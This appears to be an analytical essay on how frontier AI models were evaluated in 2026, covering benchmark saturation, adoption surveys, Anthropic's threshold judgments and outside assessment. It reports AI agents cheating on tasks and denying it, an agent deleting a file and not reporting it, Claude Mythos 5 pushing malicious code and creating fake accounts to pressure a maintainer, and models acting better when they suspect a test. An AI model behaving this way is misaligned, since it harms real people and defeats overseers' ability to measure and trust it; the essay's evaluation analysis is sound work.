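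Faster research could turn a small lead into a large one. If two companies have equally good models today and one improves at 1.9 times the old rate while the other improves at 1.4 times, then after twelve months the first will be ahead by what used to be six months of progress. Their benchmark scores today would not predict this gap.

### Why businesses report smaller effects

Surveys of ordinary businesses show much less change. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share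 as before.

The models may be less useful than their scores suggest, which fits their poor results on GDPx and the Remote Labor Index. Or their impact may lag behind their capability, because a company has to choose a model, connect it to its records, decide who checks the output and reorganise jobs around it. By the time profits change and a survey records the change, developers have replaced the model several times.

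McKinsey's question also doesn't measure whether the benefits grow at companies that already gain from AI. A firm counts the same whether AI raises its profit by 1% or 10%. Competition can hide benefits too. If every insurer processes claims more cheaply and cuts its prices, customers gain and profits stay the same.

In a usage survey, METR (2026) distinguished the speed people gain from the value they gain, because people use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Someone who makes twenty charts in an hour instead of in two days has become much faster, but the company has gained little if nobody needed more than two of them.

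AI companies' revenue gives a different impression, since customers rarely keep paying for something useless. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue shows that people want the product, but it doesn't show that the product has made them more productive, and some of it comes from companies that are still experimenting.

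If the delay lies mainly in adoption, firms that adopted AI early and reorganised around it should show clear gains first. Anthropic fits that prediction, but it is unusual in that its work is largely code and experiments that computers can check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that even for AI research, most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. None of the surveys distinguishes between leading models, so the buyer at the insurance company can't use them to judge whether B is worth more than A.

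### How often models cheat

The harm a model does in use depends on how it tends to behave as well as on what it can do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The three models that Artificial Analysis ranked highest for capability in November cheated at very different rates.

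| Model | Capability rank | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 8.0% |

The second and third models on the capability ranking differ tenfold in how often they cheat. A company that gave each model 10,000 tasks like these could expect about 80 cases of cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra and 800 by Gemini 4 Neon. The numbers would probably be lower in practice, because many real tasks offer less opportunity to cheat.

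The test is small, however, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a cheating rate of 4%, and one that always cheats in two has a rate of 8%. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon could therefore come from a single scenario, and a different set of 25 might reverse their order.

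Some gaps are too large for that explanation. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and that Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rate as Fable 5.2. Developers' methods therefore probably matter a great deal, and a model can be among the most capable without being among the most dishonest.

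A low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them did not admit it when asked.

Cheating could cancel out a small advantage in ability. Suppose model B reads claims slightly more accurately than model A but occasionally marks a claim as checked without reading it. The buyer's staff would assume those claims had been checked, so B could cost the company more than A even though it makes fewer reading errors. The buyer would need to test for this separately, because a benchmark that scores only the final answers would not reveal it.

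### An attack that testers replayed

A more serious case came from the institute's own testing in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. With so few runs, the true rate of such behaviour under those conditions could have been from about 11% to 35%.

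The institute then replayed the situation in simulation with several models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were being tested.

The second finding makes the first hard to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it believes the people involved are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a quarter of runs, testers will see attacks in 15%. If its successor follows the same pattern but suspects a test in three quarters of runs, they will see attacks in 5%. The measured rate would fall by two thirds, even though both models would treat real people the same way.

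Better training could also explain the improvement, and the greater suspicion could be a side effect of greater ability. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Testers can limit the comparison to runs in which neither model mentioned a test, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in writing.

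A model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to how it will act. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

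They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation seems simulated. Good behaviour in the same circumstances deserves less weight, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. This makes strong models harder to compare, since a more capable model that is also better at recognising tests may look safer for that reason alone.

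### What a low score can rule out

Developers have also used tests of ability to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The argument needs a task that any dangerous model could do, so that a model that fails it must lack the dangerous ability. Passing the task doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, because the dangerous ability may require much more.

A written driving test works the same way. Failing it is a good reason to keep a learner off the road, because someone who doesn't know what the road signs mean isn't ready to drive alone. A perfect score removes that reason but doesn't show that she can drive. Two learners with perfect scores may differ greatly in how well they drive, and the examiner has to take them out in a car to find out.

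In the same way, once two models have both passed a developer's test, the argument is gone for both, however far apart they are.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows what happens when a developer's tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy at the time, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen a set of tasks on which a low score would show that a model had not crossed it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives these results for those tasks, along with one from an easier set of programming problems.

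| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code run faster | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental software around the model |
| Making a small language model train faster | 4 times | 34 times |
| Set of research tasks (weighted score) | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Writing a compiler for an unusual language (harder cases) | 90% | 66% |
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

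Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated most of these tests and that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold. It planned to stop using them.

The results closest to the thresholds show that a small margin can mean little. On the research tasks, the older Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604, so both models were barely above the threshold, and the gap between them did not affect the argument. On the programming problems, Opus 4.6 was just below the threshold, but if only three of the 45 problems were impossible, it solved more than half of the rest. Anthropic had tried to select valid problems, but three impossible ones among the 45 would not be surprising, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified later that month found serious faults in at least 82 of its 500 problems.

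With no useful tests left, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with better software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It then reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final number who thought Opus 4.6 could do this as zero out of 16.

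The staff thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job but had trouble revising its plans, finding simple solutions and managing a week's work when the instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic also found that the model had failed some research tasks that entry-level researchers would have found straightforward. Anthropic still described its position as a "gray zone" and expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

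METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several faults in this evidence. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. The questionnaire was titled as a survey about the threshold and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge the model's effect on their work, because programmers in its own trial had badly misjudged their speed.

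Despite this, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had reached a correct conclusion from a weak argument, but anyone who had to decide in February did not yet have the evidence from public use.

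In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also thought the release was justified, but he concluded that the system for deciding such questions had broken down. He added that other developers' systems were worse.

Another weakness in the testing process was that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 itself to fix faults in the testing software and analyse results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could influence the measurement of its own abilities, but thought this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. The risk grows as models improve, because people become more likely to accept code they don't fully understand.

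### From February to November 2026

In its spring review, METR had also argued that Anthropic was asking too narrow a question. METR said a model that couldn't completely replace any researcher might still be dangerous, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose what to work on. Over the following months, attention moved from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much it sped up research. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

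| Date in 2026 | Document | Judgment about AI research |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 system card | Cannot replace an entry-level researcher |
| June | Mythos 5 system card | Well below the company's human engineers |
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Research significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | About twice as fast |
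| November 10 | Anthropic's securities filing | Threshold met, because of expected progress |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Mowshowitz. The August judgment was less certain than it looked. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company said the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

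The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, since METR's 95% interval for October ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Yet readers of the public report would have learned only that the company was below the threshold. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the probability of having crossed it is much more informative than a yes or no on whether it was crossed.

Anthropic's threshold is met if a company-wide acceleration is either observed or expected. In the November filing, the company relied on expected acceleration, citing future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had read the assessment as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. The two positions differ on whether the acceleration had already happened, but either would meet the threshold.

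Anthropic's judgments about biology also became less certain. In June, it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below the same threshold "with some uncertainty", so it had still not conceded this threshold as it had the one for research. It already treated both models as able to give meaningful help with known weapons and restricted access accordingly.

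### Will fixed benchmarks soon be unable to rule out danger?

In early 2026, Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that the trouble with Opus 4.6 would extend to other models. A year earlier, people could still point to tasks that no model could do. By then, the best models reliably completed all but about a dozen tasks in METR's set, and many academic benchmarks were close to saturation. He predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in leading models.

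His main reason is cost. A test that strong models fail has to contain long, difficult tasks, and testers need people to attempt them for comparison. Fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Building the benchmark also takes time, and models may saturate it before it is finished.

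Hard benchmarks still exist. The best model scored 12% on GDPx in November 2026, and METR has added longer tasks to its set. But low scores don't refute his argument by themselves, because failing a task rules out danger only if a dangerous model would have to be able to do that task. A model might fail at chip design or corporate law and still be able to find and exploit software flaws. METR's new tasks also illustrate the problem of cost, since most of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

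The prediction concerns 2027, so it is too early to judge, but for cybersecurity it had largely come true before he made it. Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of the Cybench exercises given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic said its current benchmarks could no longer track progress. A sufficiently demanding test of long-term research might still be possible, but the Opus 4.6 case shows how quickly models can pass the tests a developer has prepared.

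### What could replace the benchmarks

The first of three alternatives Chan considers is uplift trials. He objects that they take too long to guide decisions about the newest models, as the 2025 laboratory trial did. In trials of programmers, some people refuse to work without AI, which biases the results, and METR expects this bias to get worse as models improve.

Trials also have trouble ruling out rare successes. If none of the 77 people who used AI in the laboratory trial had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been almost 4%. An upper limit that low might be reassuring for an ordinary risk, but not for a pandemic.

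The second alternative is to ask experts, which is quick and can cover abilities that no test measures. Chan objects that outside forecasters may not know enough, and that people outside a company may distrust its surveys of its own staff. Both groups have made mistakes, with some estimates too high and others too low. Forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

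METR suggested that the Opus 4.6 survey include more respondents, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer for chances below 1% or let respondents give any percentage. These changes would make the answers more informative, but the respondents would still have a conflict of interest because they would work for the company that wants to release the model.

The third alternative is to give outside assessors access to a company's private information and let them publish their conclusions. Chan thought such efforts were in their infancy when he wrote. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough test of the idea so far. It produced an estimate based partly on unreleased models and internal records, which no public benchmark could have shown. The terms also improved. Anthropic could veto publication of the spring review, but by autumn it could only redact, and METR could tell readers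 when a redaction mattered.

Chan objects that the public has to trust the assessor, and the redactions made this a serious problem in practice. Brinsa quotes METR saying that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

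Companies also choose whether to give outside assessors access to their models. Anthropic skipped the UK AI Security Institute's tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Because companies can decline outside testing, it gives weak protection when protection is most needed.

Governments could reduce both problems by requiring access or by collecting sensitive figures in confidence. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors propose measures that a company could report this way, such as how it divides its computing power, how much it spends on computing compared with staff, how often it uses AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Many of these would still be informative after models could no longer score higher on any test. A company could still misreport them,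 so someone would have to check the records.

As Lawrence Chan also points out, all three alternatives can reassure people only while models are in fact not dangerous. Once an accurate measurement shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the case for releasing it must rest on safeguards. Anthropic's policy required such a case for models that crossed AI R&D-4, including an account of how the company had reduced the risk from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. The safety official would then need evidence about what the model does when it could cause harm, and such evidence becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.
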